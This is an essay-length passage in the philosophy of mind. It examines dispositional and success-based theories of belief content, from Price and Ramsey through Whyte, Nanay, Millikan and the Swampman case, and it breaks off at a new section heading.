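Price found a solution in Frank Ramsey's remarks on inference. On this view, to believe something is to be disposed to use it as a premise in practical reasoning, which ends in a conclusion like "so let me do this". The man at breakfast still had "toadstools are poisonous" among his premises, but he lacked "this is a toadstool". Price thought that this version was not circular, but people also reason from premises they don't believe. Before a party, Joe might assume, to be on the safe side, that his fridge is empty, and buy another crate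 of beer. The theory has to distinguish his assumption from a real premise, and it would be circular to say that a real premise is one he believes.

Even with this repair, what people do is poor evidence of what they believe. In one of Price's cases, a man who knows that coal gas explodes strikes a match in a cellar that smells of it. He may want to blow up the house for the insurance money, or he may have a cold and not recognize the smell. Or he may have panicked, in which case he still has the belief but fear has stopped it from guiding him. Philosophers call a disposition masked when it is present but something blocks its exercise, as when foam packing protects a fragile glass. King Canute ordered the tide to go back, as a man might if he believed that he ruled the sea, but he did it because he believed that he didn't and wanted to prove it.

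### Why only practical reasoning?

In a later Gifford Lecture, Price asked why the theory should count only practical reasoning, since people use their beliefs as premises in all kinds of reasoning. His example was a man who says that a college quadrangle is square, walks round it two minutes later, and feels no surprise at finding one side three yards longer than another. Unless the man is half asleep, or thinks that quadrangles change shape, it is hard to accept that he believed what he said. Similarly, if Joe believes that there is beer in his fridge, he should be ready to conclude that the fridge isn't empty and that his sister didn't finish the beer, even if he has no use for either conclusion.

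Price described belief as spreading from a proposition to its consequences, often weakening on the way. Someone who is certain that heavy rain will last all day may only suspect that the brook will be impassable by evening. If this is meant to define belief, it is again circular, because what spreads is belief. A theorist could say instead that one set of dispositions tends to produce another, but would still need to say which sets go together. Saying "those for a proposition and its consequences" relies on the content of both.

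Price also pointed to beliefs on which people never act. He believed that a land bridge had once joined Britain to the Continent, but he had never acted on that belief. He accepted that he might have done so if he had been a palaeontologist, and that the theory requires only that a person *would* act. But if only his actions could reveal the belief, he could never have found out that he had it, and he obviously knew that he did. A defender might answer that one can bet on anything, and W. V. Quine did include a readiness to accept a wager among the dispositions that can make up a belief. This gives Price's belief a possible effect on action, but it doesn't explain how he knew he had the belief without ever being offered a bet.

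The objection about reasoning seems to me the more damaging of the two.

 

Once Price restated acting as practical reasoning, the theory lost the main attraction of appealing to action, which is that observers can describe a bodily movement without mentioning any thoughts. If the step from "there is beer in the fridge" to "so I'll go to the kitchen" counts, there is no obvious reason to exclude the step to "so the fridge isn't empty".

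Price concluded that belief is a "multiform disposition", which shows itself in actions, hopes, fears, surprise, doubt and inference. Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, develops a similar view, and the beer in Joe's fridge is his example. He divides the dispositions that people associate with the belief into three kinds:

- Behavioural dispositions include saying that there is beer in the fridge, looking there when one wants a beer, and offering one to a thirsty guest.
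- Phenomenal dispositions are dispositions to have certain experiences, such as saying the sentence silently to oneself or feeling surprised to find the beer gone.
- Cognitive dispositions include drawing conclusions, such as that there is beer in the house, and acquiring desires that fit the belief.

No single disposition on the list is necessary or sufficient for Joe to believe that there is beer in the fridge. The more of them he has, and the more central they are, the more accurate it is to say that he believes it. Some failures to show these dispositions don't count against the belief, such as when he is too stingy to offer his guest a beer or when speaking would set off a bomb.

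Sometimes the dispositions conflict. Geraldine sincerely denies that her teenage son smokes marijuana, yet she is suspicious when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes, and in some moods she would tell her therapist that he smokes it. Schwitzgebel thinks that once we know all her dispositions, there is no further fact about what she really believes. This view is plausible for Geraldine, and it fits fairly well with the case of Tom, who had forgotten his keys.

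Schwitzgebel's account completes the move away from action that Price began. Only one of the three kinds of disposition requires behaviour, and a person who could not act might still have the other two. The account can also explain how Price knew he believed in the land bridge, since he could notice himself agreeing that it had existed.

### The aunt at the station

Roderick Chisholm objected that nobody can say what a belief disposes someone to do without mentioning other mental states. In his example, as Schwitzgebel retells it, Geronimo believes that his aunt will arrive at the railway terminal in twenty-five minutes. He is disposed to go there and pick her up only if he wants to and isn't too confused about the way. If he dreads her visits, the same belief may lead him to leave town. Defining the desire first doesn't help, because wanting to meet his aunt disposes him to go to the terminal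 only if he believes she will be there.

Defining belief through speech doesn't avoid this problem. In *Perceiving* (1957), Chisholm considers A. J. Ayer's suggestion that a man believes in unicorns if, among other things, he is disposed to utter sentences with words that refer to unicorns. This definition needs an account of what makes a word refer to something. Rudolf Carnap had proposed that a word's meaning for a speaker is the condition an object must meet before the speaker is willing to apply the word to it. Suppose Karl, who speaks German, mistakes a fox for a dog and calls it "Hund". On Carnap's proposal, the fox meets the condition for "Hund", so Karl has made no mistake. Chisholm's obvious repair was to say that the object must meet the condition that Karl *believes* it to meet, but this explains the word's meaning through belief, so belief can't in turn be defined through words.

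Schwitzgebel accepts Chisholm's point but denies that it harms his account. He wants to say when it is right to describe Joe as believing something, and he is happy to mention other beliefs and desires to do so. This is a good defence of his project, but it means that his account doesn't answer the status question. Someone who wonders how any state comes to have content learns only that a state with one content usually comes with states that have other contents.

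### Defining all the attitudes together

Functionalists hold that what makes something a belief or desire is what tends to cause it and what it tends to cause. They usually want the definition that Schwitzgebel does without, and they try to get it by defining all the attitudes at once. A very small part of such a definition might run:

*There are states x and y such that light from a bottle in the fridge tends to cause x, several hours without a drink tend to cause y, and x and y together tend to cause walking to the fridge.*

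Joe believes that there is beer in the fridge if he is in state x, and wants a drink if he is in state y. The definition contains no mental words. The method resembles solving simultaneous equations, where x + y = 5 and x − y = 1 together determine that x is 3, though neither does so alone.

Behaviour alone does not settle what someone believes. If Joe walks to the fridge, he may believe the beer is there and want to drink it, or he may believe it is in the cellar and want to keep away from it. According to Schwitzgebel, this is why the functionalists David Armstrong and Sydney Shoemaker included the typical causes of mental states in their accounts, as well as the effects. Engel offers a shorter formula, in which someone who believes a proposition is disposed to act and think in ways that would satisfy his desires if the proposition were true. Because this formula mentions desires, it still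 depends on the longer definition.

Defining the attitudes together answers the charge of circularity, but the definition is hard to fill in. Joe can offer a guest a beer with a nod, a shout from the kitchen or a text message, and these movements have little in common except that they are all offers. If the functionalist lists the movements, the definition will fit only creatures who move and speak as Joe does, but listing offers brings back a word that presupposes meaning. It may be enough to define fetching a beer as the bottle ending up in Joe's hand, but no definition that simple is available for saying that there is beer, as Karl and the fox showed.

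It is also unclear whether this pattern of causes and effects is enough to make a state a belief. Many things have states with particular causes and effects, and most of those things have no beliefs.

### Salt and the marks of intentionality

Chisholm objected that the analysis puts too much of the mind into its account of dispositions. Another worry is that dispositions are not distinctively mental, since inorganic objects have them too. Martin and Pfeifer (1986), in *Intentionality and the non-psychological*, argue that the usual accounts of intentionality fail to exclude the dispositions of such objects. They call this "a quick road to panpsychism", the view that everything has a mind, and conclude that philosophers need a better account. Place (1996), in *Intentionality as the Mark of the Dispositional*, concludes instead that the accounts describe intentionality correctly and that it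 is a feature of dispositions in general.

The table applies the five marks that they discuss to Joe and to some salt in a salt cellar.

| Mark | Joe | The salt | Does the salt have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object need not exist | He can want a beer when there is none | It is soluble even if it never dissolves | Yes, with a qualification |
| An embedded statement may be false | He can believe that there is beer when there is none | It can make it the case that the soup is salty, even if nobody adds it | Only in contrived sentences |
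| Swapping two names for one thing can turn a truth into a falsehood | He may not know that the beer is his birthday present | It dissolves in water under any name | No |
| The state is directed at something | His desire is for beer | Its solubility is a readiness to dissolve | Yes |
| The object may be indeterminate | He can want a beer without wanting any particular bottle | It is soluble, but not at any particular time or in any particular glass | Yes |

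Place argues that the marks the salt has belong to states, while the other two belong to the sentences that describe states. The qualification about the first mark comes from Chisholm, who required that neither a sentence nor its denial should settle whether the object exists. "He is able to visit India" fails a test of this kind, because if he isn't able to visit India, it follows that he doesn't visit it. Likewise, a substance that isn't soluble in water isn't dissolving in water. But Joe may drink a beer that he doesn't want. So solubility is tied more closely to dissolving than a desire is to its satisfaction, though a substance can be soluble in water even if no water exists.

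Martin and Pfeifer offered a physical example of the third mark. An acid can turn a piece of litmus paper into the only pink object in a certain place. That object may also be the only one there with a certain mass, but it doesn't follow that the acid can turn the paper into the only object with that mass. Place rejects the example because a disposition always allows a range of manifestations, so no description of it can pick out a single event. A simpler reply is that the example reflects a fact about descriptions of what could happen. Too much salt can make the soup the worst dish on the table, and the worst dish may also be the one nearest the window, but salt can't make the soup the dish nearest the window. This doesn't show that the salt regards the soup in one way and not another.

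Place thinks that the third mark isn't a mark of minds either. When people report Joe's belief, they are in effect quoting what he would say if someone asked him, and he wouldn't say that his birthday present was in the fridge. In support, Place cites Donald Davidson's observation that if a dog is pleased that Victor has returned, and Victor is the Bishop of Sodor and Man, one can say that the dog is pleased that the Bishop has returned. But a dog that greets Victor at the door may growl at him when he wears a mask. The dog then responds to one man as if he were two, which salt never does, and no words are involved.

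The salt's directedness is also rather thin, since it amounts to the fact that one has to mention dissolving to say what solubility is. Mumford (1999) argues in *Intentionality and the physical* that a functionalist account of dispositions has the advantages claimed for physical intentionality without suggesting that salt has a mind. The salt's solubility is indeterminate in the way that Joe's desire for a beer is, but it isn't directed at a particular thing, as his thought about one bottle is. The salt would dissolve just as readily in an exactly similar glass of water, whereas the woman on the train was thinking about her own bicycle and not its double.

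### What salt lacks

Place accepts that mental dispositions differ from physical ones and suggests several differences. People have far more dispositions than salt does, and more complex ones, but he admits this is a matter of degree. Animals also correct their course when they stray from a goal, which salt doesn't do. A thermostat corrects itself too, so Place adds that its designer chose its goal, whereas animals choose their own and people often choose theirs by deliberating in words. This is probably true, but choosing and deliberating are already mental, so a theorist who uses them to explain what makes a disposition mental faces Chisholm's objection again.

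Hacker suggests a different contrast, between salt, which can't refrain from dissolving in water under the right conditions, and people, who can do many things or refrain from doing them. He calls these abilities "two-way powers" and denies that belief is a disposition at all. Joe can decide to leave the beer where it is, but he can't decide not to be surprised by an empty fridge, and his surprise is as good a sign of his belief as his walk to the kitchen.

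A better candidate is the fact that Joe's belief has no standard effect of its own, which was a problem for Braithwaite. The belief sends Joe to the fridge if he wants a beer, leads him to lie if he is stingy, and makes him cancel a trip to the shop if he was going only for beer. Salt, by contrast, does much the same thing whenever it is put in enough water. But a vending machine with a coin in it also does different things depending on which button someone presses, so this flexibility can't be sufficient.

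Most obviously, the salt can't be wrong. Hacker points out that anyone who believes something is either right or wrong about it. If Joe's sister has drunk the beer, Joe is wrong. Salt doesn't dissolve if it stays in the cellar for ever or somebody drops it into saturated brine, but it hasn't made a mistake. The marks of intentionality allow for objects that don't exist, but that isn't enough for misrepresentation.

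To count as a belief, a disposition therefore needs a standard by which it can be wrong, and that standard can't come only from an observer. Peirce hinted at one when he wrote, in a passage Engel quotes, that a belief is a habit of acting that will produce "desired results only if the proposition is true". If Joe walks to the fridge and finds only milk, he doesn't get what he wanted. The salt can't fail in this sense, because it doesn't want anything. But Peirce's standard depends on Joe's desire for a beer, and the content of that desire also needs explaining.

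## Ramsey's chicken and content fixed by successful action

Peirce thought that acting on a belief gets people what they want only if the belief is true. The Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey, who read Peirce closely, used this connection to explain what a belief is about. His example of a chicken comes from his 1927 paper "Facts and Propositions", reprinted in *Foundations of Mathematics and Other Logical Essays* (1931).

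Ramsey's chicken has had unpleasant experiences with a certain sort of caterpillar and no longer eats them. Ramsey remarked that one can say it believes the caterpillars are poisonous and mean nothing more than that. He suggested that its behaviour is connected with poison because its actions are "such as to be useful if, and only if, the caterpillars were actually poisonous". More generally, a set of actions might count as a belief that p if p is necessary and sufficient for those actions to be useful. The belief is then true if the actions are useful.

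A table shows where the condition comes from. Suppose a caterpillar is worth n to the chicken as food, and the poison, if present, does harm h.

| | The caterpillar is poisonous | The caterpillar is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| The chicken eats it | n − h | n |
| The chicken leaves it alone | 0 | 0 |

Avoiding the caterpillar is useful if it turns out better than eating it, so the value of eating it must be below zero. If the caterpillar is harmless, that value is above zero as long as the caterpillar has some food value. If it is poisonous, the value is below zero as long as the harm from the poison, h, is greater than the food value, n. So when both conditions hold, avoiding the caterpillar is useful if and only if it is poisonous.

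Both provisos matter. A starving chicken might do better to eat a mildly poisonous caterpillar. The table also leaves out other dangers. If a harmless caterpillar is in full view of a hawk, avoiding the caterpillar is useful even though it contains no poison. Avoidance is useful when eating the caterpillar would do more harm than good. To say that the chicken's belief is about poison in particular, one has to exclude the hawk, perhaps on the grounds that hawks had nothing to do with how the chicken came to avoid caterpillars. This is reasonable, but it makes the content depend on the chicken's past as well as on what is useful now.

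A habit of refusing also has to be assessed differently from a single refusal. If a proportion q of these caterpillars are poisonous, eating them brings n − qh on average, so the habit is beneficial whenever q is greater than n/h. With n = 1 and h = 10, refusing is better if more than one caterpillar in ten is poisonous. A chicken with a sensible habit could therefore be refusing harmless caterpillars most of the time. In that case, it would behave the same way whether it believed *this is poisonous*, which would usually be false, or *this isn't worth the risk*, which would usually be true.

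Ramsey didn't pursue these questions. He said he preferred to discuss beliefs expressed in words, and he explained these partly by names that mean objects and partly by the causes and effects of believing. He ended the paper by explaining the meaning of a sentence by the actions that asserting it would lead to, or by its possible causes and effects. He said he felt certain of this but "of nothing more definite".

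### Whyte's principle

In 1990 Jamie Whyte extended the idea to beliefs of every kind, under the name "success semantics". According to his principle, which Nanay (2012) quotes in *Success semantics*, a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that the action the belief and a desire would together cause fulfils that desire. This must hold for "any desire" with which the belief might combine.

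Suppose Joe believes there is beer in his fridge. If he wants a beer, he goes to the fridge. If he wants to please a guest, he tells the guest to look there, and if he wants to hide the beer from his sister, he goes to move it to the cellar. All these actions will get him what he wants if there is beer in the fridge. One action would not be enough to show that his belief is about beer, because if Joe goes to the fridge only for a cold drink, he will also succeed if he finds lemonade.

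The words "any desire" also prevent useful false beliefs from being counterexamples. Dokic and Engel (2004), in *Ramsey's Principle Re-Situated*, mention David Papineau's example of people who fight better because they falsely believe that they won't be injured. But if one of them wants to get home unhurt with as little to carry as possible, the same belief will lead him to leave his armour behind, and he will get hurt. The belief would serve every desire he might have only if he really were safe. This separates success semantics from the doctrine that critics found in James, that a belief is true if it is useful. Ramsey himself held that saying it is true that Caesar was murdered adds nothing to saying that Caesar was murdered.

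Most actions depend on several beliefs. In *Tempered Pragmatism*, Rumfitt (2016) discusses an example from the Cambridge philosopher D. H. Mellor, who defended a version of the theory. A man who wants a cider walks to the pub because he believes that it is open and that it sells cider. He gets his cider only if both beliefs are true, so we can't tell from this walk alone which belief is about opening hours. On another day he wants a beer. His belief that the pub is open still helps send him there, but his belief about cider doesn't. Comparing enough actions should separate the two beliefs, much as solving simultaneous equations separates the unknowns.

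Whyte's principle concerns a *belief's* truth condition, so on its own it answers only the content question. Shojaeenejad states a more ambitious version of the theory in *Success Semantics*, on which a state of someone's brain is the belief that P because it tends to combine with their desires to cause behaviour that would fulfil those desires if P were true. This would also answer the status question, at least for someone who already has desires.

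### Obstacles nobody thought of

Robert Brandom objected in 1994 that ignorance can ruin an action as easily as error can. Suppose a woman wants a drink and believes, truly, that the glass in front of her contains water. She reaches for it, but someone has glued it to the table. Her action fails because she has no belief about the glue, not because she has a false one. John Perry made a similar point about gravity. In space the water would fly out of the glass and onto her face, but people who reach for a glass don't usually have beliefs about the local force of gravity.

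One could say that her belief is true only if there is water in the glass, the glass is loose, gravity is normal, and so on. Dokic and Engel think that Ramsey could have given this answer and that it is correct but doesn't go far enough, because Brandom and Perry appeal to what people ordinarily take such beliefs to mean. That appeal is strong, since glue under a glass doesn't make it false that there is water in it.

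Whyte instead gave the woman one more belief, that nothing will get in her way. If the glass is stuck, that belief is false, and the principle survives. Nanay argues that no belief can do what Whyte needs. If she expected the glass to be stuck, she wouldn't reach for it, but failing to expect an obstacle isn't the same as believing that there is none. People also try things they think have only a fair chance of working. One could define the extra belief as whatever would guarantee success when added to the others, but then it would guarantee success only by definition.

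Mellor's answer was that the pub's being open is necessary and sufficient for the man's getting a cider "in its circumstances". Rumfitt asks which circumstances these are. If they are simply the ones where the man gets a cider if and only if the pub is open, the theory is empty. Rumfitt takes Mellor to mean the circumstances in which the man's belief and desire are each necessary, and together sufficient, to make him go. But in those circumstances, the pub's being open may be neither sufficient nor necessary for his getting a cider. He may walk to the open pub and find that he has no money, or he may find the pub closed and meet a friend in the car park who gives him a bottle.

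Dokic and Engel offer a more ingenious reply, based on knowledge. A man who sees that it is raining is in a position to know that his eyes are working, even if he has never thought about it. In the same way, they argue, someone who is lifting a glass is in a position to know that it isn't glued down. She doesn't need to know this beforehand, because she can learn it by lifting the glass. All the beliefs that guarantee her success are therefore within her reach, even if she has never considered them.

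González de Prado Salas (2018), in *Still Unsuccessful*, points out that this works only when the action succeeds. A woman whose glass is stuck doesn't lift it, so she can't learn from lifting it that it is loose. To save the principle, Dokic and Engel must show that she has a false belief when she fails, but they have shown only that she could have true beliefs when she succeeds. It is hard to see how they could answer this objection.

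González de Prado Salas also argues that the problem would remain even if people did represent the absence of every obstacle. Suppose a cook believes that the water in a pot is boiling. If she puts pasta in it, her success also depends on the pasta not being rotten. If she uses the water to set a thermometer to 100°C, rotten pasta doesn't matter, but salt in the water does. Comparing the two actions removes the pasta and the salt from the content of her belief. But somebody knocking over the pot would spoil both actions, and so would very low air pressure, which makes water boil at a much lower temperature. However many actions one compares, they may share an obstacle, and its absence then remains part of the content. An adult has many uses for boiling water, so perhaps little of this extra content remains in her case. The problem is worse for a young child or an animal that does only one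 or two things with a belief.

Simon Blackburn holds that when success is no accident, it is partly explained by things being as the person thinks they are. He doesn't claim that truth guarantees success, so the woman with the stuck glass is no counterexample, because she doesn't succeed. He applies his view to the parts of a thought. Roughly, a name refers to a thing if, when actions based on thoughts containing the name succeed, they typically do so partly because of something about that thing. But successes also depend on gravity and the weather. González de Prado Salas observes that an explanation of how a bird caught an insect may mention the insect's path or the state of the atmosphere, depending on what the inquirer wants to know. Blackburn therefore needs a reason why the bird represents the path and not the atmosphere.

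### Desires, bets and explanations

Joe's walk to the fridge succeeds if it gets him what he wants. Success semantics therefore explains the content of beliefs by the content of desires, which invites Chisholm's objection that each attitude presupposes the other. Ramsey said he had taken his pragmatism from Bertrand Russell, who had suggested that a desire is for whatever ends it. Wittgenstein replied that if he wanted an apple and somebody took away his appetite by punching him in the stomach, the punch would be what he had wanted. Whyte tried to exclude such cases by considering only what normally satisfies a desire and makes the person more likely to act the same way again. This excludes the punch, but "normally" needs explaining. It also doesn't fit a woman who wants her great-grandchildren to be happy, since she will die before anything could satisfy her.

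Mellor accepted that the contents of beliefs, desires and actions have to be defined together, and thought this no worse than physicists defining force and mass together. But physicists can measure acceleration without knowing force or mass. The nearest equivalent here is bodily movement, which doesn't determine what someone believes and wants. Joe's walk to the fridge would fit thoughts of milk as well as thoughts of beer, until he opens the door, pushes the milk aside and looks behind it. So what he does when he finds something has to count too, as it did for James.

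Uncertain beliefs raise a different problem. Tang (2014), in *Success Semantics and Partial Belief*, describes Ida, who believes that p with a strength of only 0.5. Somebody offers her a bet that pays $500 if p is false and costs nothing otherwise. She likes money, so she accepts. Her action gets her what she wants if and only if p is false, so Whyte's principle seems to give her belief that p the truth condition *not-p*.

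Making Ida more confident doesn't remove the problem. If her degree of belief in p is c, the bet is worth (1 − c) × $500 to her, which is $250 at 0.5, $5 at 0.99 and 50 cents at 0.999. She has a reason to accept at any level of confidence short of certainty, although at 0.999 most people would say that she simply believes that p. On the usual account of degrees of belief, being 99.9% confident that p and having a 0.1% doubt about it are the same state, which counts against the objection that her doubt, rather than her belief, leads her to accept the bet.

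Dokic and Engel reply, like Whyte, that the principle applies to full beliefs. The content of Ida's belief is whatever would guarantee the success of the actions it would cause if she were certain. They add that nobody can say how strong a belief is without first saying what it is a belief in. Tang finds the reply about full belief unsatisfactory, and it has at least one obvious difficulty. Ida is equally uncertain between p and not-p, so her state could turn into certainty of either. Choosing certainty that p because hers is a belief *that p* assumes the content that needs explaining. The reply would work if her brain recorded the strength of a belief separately from its subject, so that one could increase the strength without changing anything else. Perhaps brains do work like that, but Whyte gave no reason to think so.

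Peter Godfrey-Smith objected in 1996 that content defined by success can't explain success. People say that Joe got his beer because he was right about where it was. If being right just means meeting the condition for success, this explanation seems no better than saying that opium puts people to sleep because it has the power to put people to sleep. Fisher replies in *Representational Content and the Keys to Success* that describing people's beliefs does help to explain their success, but can do so only if content has a definitional link to success.

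Fisher is right that the explanation isn't empty. Anyone who hears that Joe's belief was true learns that there was beer in the fridge, which helps explain how he got one by going there. Similarly, a front-door key is by definition a key that opens the front door, but we still learn something from hearing that a man got in with his key and not through a window. It is less clear that such explanations require a link between content and success. A philosopher who thinks that Joe's belief is about beer because of the bottles he put in the fridge last night can explain Joe's success in the same way.

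### Reaching for an apple

Nanay responds to these difficulties by returning to Ramsey's caution about which beliefs the theory covers. He applies the theory only to the states that immediately precede and guide bodily actions, which he calls pragmatic representations. Before someone can pick up an apple, she has to represent its position to reach in the right direction, its size to open her hand far enough, and its weight to lift with the right force.

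Nanay argues that these states are not beliefs. People who put on goggles that shift everything to the left throw a basketball to the left of the basket. After several attempts they learn to get it in. When they take the goggles off, they miss again until they have relearned the throw. While they relearn it, he says, they see the basket in front of them and their beliefs about where it is stay the same, but the state that steers the throw changes.

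On his account, a correct pragmatic representation makes success more likely, though not certain, whatever else is in the person's mind. This avoids the problem of other beliefs. It also avoids the problem of unforeseen obstacles, because the representation can be correct even if the apple explodes when she touches it. The representation's content is the condition that raises the probability of success in this way for the action the representation immediately guides. A further clause selects the whole action, such as grasping the apple, rather than a part of it, such as reaching out.

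Nanay accepts that such states don't represent which individual a person is dealing with. Cary Grant was born Archibald Leach, and the state that guides Judy's hand is the same whether she wants to slap Archibald Leach or Cary Grant. It represents the position and angle of a face, not whose face it is. For the same reason, the state that guides the woman's hand to the handlebars outside the station would be the same whether the bicycle was hers or the thief's substitute, so a different theory is needed to explain her thought on the train.

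González de Prado Salas argues that Nanay's account fails even for simple movements, such as a frog shooting its tongue at a fly. Suppose the frog aims at spot A. Its tongue lands on A 80% of the time, on B, just to the right, 10% of the time, and misses every spot the rest of the time. The fly is equally likely to be in any of a hundred spots. If the fly is at B, the frog has a 10% chance of catching it. If the fly is anywhere else, the chance is only 0.8/99, or about 0.8%, because only one of the other 99 spots is A. So the fly's being at B greatly raises the probability of success, even though the frog represents it as being at A. Choosing the condition that raises the probability *most* doesn't help, because the frog is more likely to succeed if the fly is at A and there is no gust of wind than if the fly is simply at A, and nobody would say that the frog represents the absence of wind.

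Nanay could object that a frog doesn't aim at random. When it aims at A, this is usually because it has seen a fly there, and given that, the fly's being at B makes success less likely. This answers the case of B well, but it relies on what usually causes the frog's state, so success alone no longer settles the content. It also doesn't answer the case of the wind.

Foxall and Pinheiro (2022), in *On the empirical psychology of success semantics for pragmatic representations*, doubt that psychologists can discover the content of a state that has no linguistic form without asking people what they believe, which would make beliefs indispensable after all. This seems too pessimistic, because psychologists can also measure how people act. Nanay mentions experiments with a poker chip that looks larger than it is because smaller chips surround it. When people reached for the chip, the opening of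 their hand hardly reflected the illusion. Other researchers have questioned these results, but they also relied on hand measurements.

### The bee dance

Ruth Millikan and Papineau deal with obstacles differently. They ask what a state or mechanism is *for*, and usually answer by looking at what it did in the past that explains why it exists now. According to Papineau, beliefs have the biological function of leading to success when they are true. A belief may have other uses, such as making people fight well, but these don't determine its content. As with the frog's signal, Millikan looks to the mechanism that uses a representation, which she calls its consumer. On her view, content depends on the conditions in which the consumer does its job in the "Normal" way, which is the way that explains why the mechanism survived and needn't be the most common one.

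Her best-known example is the honeybee dance. A bee that has found nectar returns to the hive and runs in a straight line on the vertical comb, waggling its body. If it runs at 40 degrees to the right of straight up, the nectar is 40 degrees to the right of the sun. The longer the run, the further away the nectar is, and one second stands for very roughly a kilometre. Other bees follow the dancer and then fly off to look for the nectar.

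The job of bees that follow a dance is to reach nectar. In the past, dances helped them do this because there was nectar at the place that corresponded to the dance. On Millikan's theory, the dance therefore represents that there is nectar at that place, and it is false if there is none. The dance can also be true when the bees fail. In 2005 J. R. Riley and colleagues reported an experiment in which they caught bees that had followed a dance, fitted them with radar transponders, and released some of them up to 250 metres from the hive. These bees flew in the direction and for the distance that the dance had indicated. The dance was accurate, but they arrived at the wrong place because the researchers had moved them. Millikan can say this without supposing that the bees had any belief about the researchers.

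The bees' success also depended on air, gravity and healthy wings. Millikan can explain why the dance isn't about those conditions. Different dances correspond to different nectar locations, while the air stays much the same whichever way the dancer runs. Blackburn could say something similar about his bird, whose movements vary with the path of the insect. This rules out most of the conditions that troubled González de Prado Salas, but not all. Past bees succeeded when there was nectar in a certain direction and nothing blocked the way there, and the second condition also varies with the angle of the dance. He thinks function-based theories face the same difficulty as Blackburn's.

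Dokic and Engel, who don't base their own theory on evolution, suggest a limited role for history. Romain Gary published novels under the name Émile Ajar. This explains why the name refers to him, but it isn't part of what the name means. In the same way, a creature's ancestry might explain why its states have the roles they do, without being part of what those states represent.

### Swampman

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stood nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, known as Swampman, walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends and goes home to write philosophy. Davidson thought that Swampman could not mean anything by its words or have any thoughts, because it had never learned the words or met the friends.

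Philosophers usually use Swampman as an objection to theories like Millikan's. He has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so on these theories none of his states has a function and he has no beliefs. But if he wants a beer, or seems to, he will go to the fridge, and he will get one if there is beer there. On Whyte's principle, he can believe there is beer in the fridge as soon as he exists, provided he also has desires. Many people would agree, since he behaves exactly like Davidson and, for all anyone can tell, feels the same.

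Millikan accepts that Swampman has no beliefs. Papineau argues that the case doesn't matter much, because he is trying to find out what beliefs actually are, as chemists found out that water is H2O, rather than to analyse the ordinary concept of belief. Imagining a liquid that looks and tastes like water but isn't H2O doesn't show that the chemists were wrong. Similarly, if all actual believers have states with functions, an imaginary exception proves little.

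This reply is fair as far as it goes, but chemists had a reason to identify water with H2O rather than with its look and taste, since being H2O explains both. It is harder to see what history explains about a belief that present structure doesn't. Swampman would find the fridge as well as Davidson would have. Defenders of function can answer that without history there is no difference between working properly and going wrong, so a copy of a diseased heart that appeared by chance wouldn't be a *defective* heart. This is their strongest point, because any theory of content must allow for error. But their view also implies that if Swampman said the same things on his first day and a year later, when he had learned enough for his states to acquire functions, only the later remarks would express beliefs.

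### States that both describe and direct

The bee dance resembles both lists in Anscombe's example of the shopper and the detective. It is wrong if there is no nectar at the place it indicates, like the detective's list, and the bees are supposed to go there, as the shopper is supposed to follow his list. Millikan calls such signals "pushmi-pullyu" representations, after the animal with a head at each end in the Doctor Dolittle stories, because they both describe how things are and direct what to do. She also gives the example of a hen's food call, which means both that there is food here and that the chicks should come and eat it. A bee or a chick can act on these signals without combining a separate belief with a separate desire.

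Andy Clark described a similar kind of inner state in *Being There* (1997). An action-oriented representation both describes some aspect of the world and prescribes ways of acting on it. One of his examples was a robot built by Maja Matarić, which recorded landmarks such as walls and corridors as combinations of its own movement and its sensor readings. The robot could use this map to guide its movements directly, without a separate program to read the map and work out what to do. Nanay's pragmatic representations are similar, since they represent an apple, for example, in terms of what is needed to pick it up by hand.

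Clark's term describes how a system stores and uses information. It doesn't explain why a state of the robot is about a corridor, so it needs support from a theory such as Whyte's or Millikan's. Such theories are most convincing for states like the robot's, because each one guides a particular kind of action, which makes it fairly clear which successes count. Ramsey's chicken is probably in a state of this kind too, since *poisonous* and *don't eat it* needn't be separate thoughts for a chicken. By contrast, Joe can use his belief about his beer for purposes he has never had before, so no particular action shows what the belief is about.

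### Caesar and the prime numbers

Ramsey began his paper with the judgement that Caesar was murdered, which is very unlike a chicken's beliefs. He acknowledged that a belief "may lead to no action at all, except in particular circumstances". Whyte can allow for this, because his principle concerns what a belief *would* cause, and a historian who believes that Caesar was murdered might bet on it. But whether she wins depends on what the referee finds in a book. If the ancient writers all lied and Caesar died of a fever, she will still collect the money, just as she would still pass an examination. The only desire whose fulfilment does depend on how Caesar died is the desire to say something true about his death, and that desire is already about Caesar.

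Blackburn's version does better here because it starts with the parts of thoughts. The historian's idea of Caesar might get its reference from actions that succeed because of something about him, such as digging for his coins where his army camped. Her idea of murder might get its content from more recent cases, where the presence of a killer matters to people's plans. She can then combine the two in a thought that never guides her actions. González de Prado Salas notes that Blackburn works with parts partly because many sentences are hardly ever used. Blackburn's version still requires some successful action connected with each part.

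Pure mathematics is a harder case because its truths hold whatever else is the case. No action succeeds or fails because there happen to be infinitely many prime numbers, so Whyte's principle can't distinguish the belief that there are from any other true belief in pure mathematics. False mathematical beliefs are just as difficult. A caretaker who thinks that 68 and 57 make 115 will put out too few chairs, but no possible circumstance would make his belief true. Mellor applied his theory only to contingent beliefs, which could have been true or false. Ramsey went further in 1927, holding that the propositions of pure mathematics are tautologies, which exclude no possibility and so express no attitude of belief at all. This is hard to accept, because a student who understands Euclid's proof for the first time acquires a new belief.

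Two years later Ramsey made a better suggestion, though it was about general beliefs, not mathematics specifically. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey* (2019), he called a simple belief a map "by which we steer". A belief about *all* things of some kind can't be a map, since the map would have to be infinite, and "our journey is over before we need its remoter parts". He took such a belief to be a rule for forming other beliefs, so someone who believes all men are mortal is ready to regard each man she meets as mortal. Similarly, a student who believes there are infinitely many primes would be ready to expect another prime after any given list. This is a readiness to think further, like the one Hume described, and Kripke's sceptic could ask about lists too long for anyone to read.

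Rumfitt thinks Mellor went wrong by considering only what follows from a belief, and not what supports it. A man may be disposed to act as if it were raining, but if he can plainly see that it isn't, nobody will say he believes it is. What supports a belief matters even more when the belief has little bearing on action. The historian would give up her belief about Caesar if the sources turned out to be forgeries, and the student would give up hers if she found a mistake in the proof, even if neither ever had occasion to act on the belief.

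## Thinkers who cannot act, imagined and real

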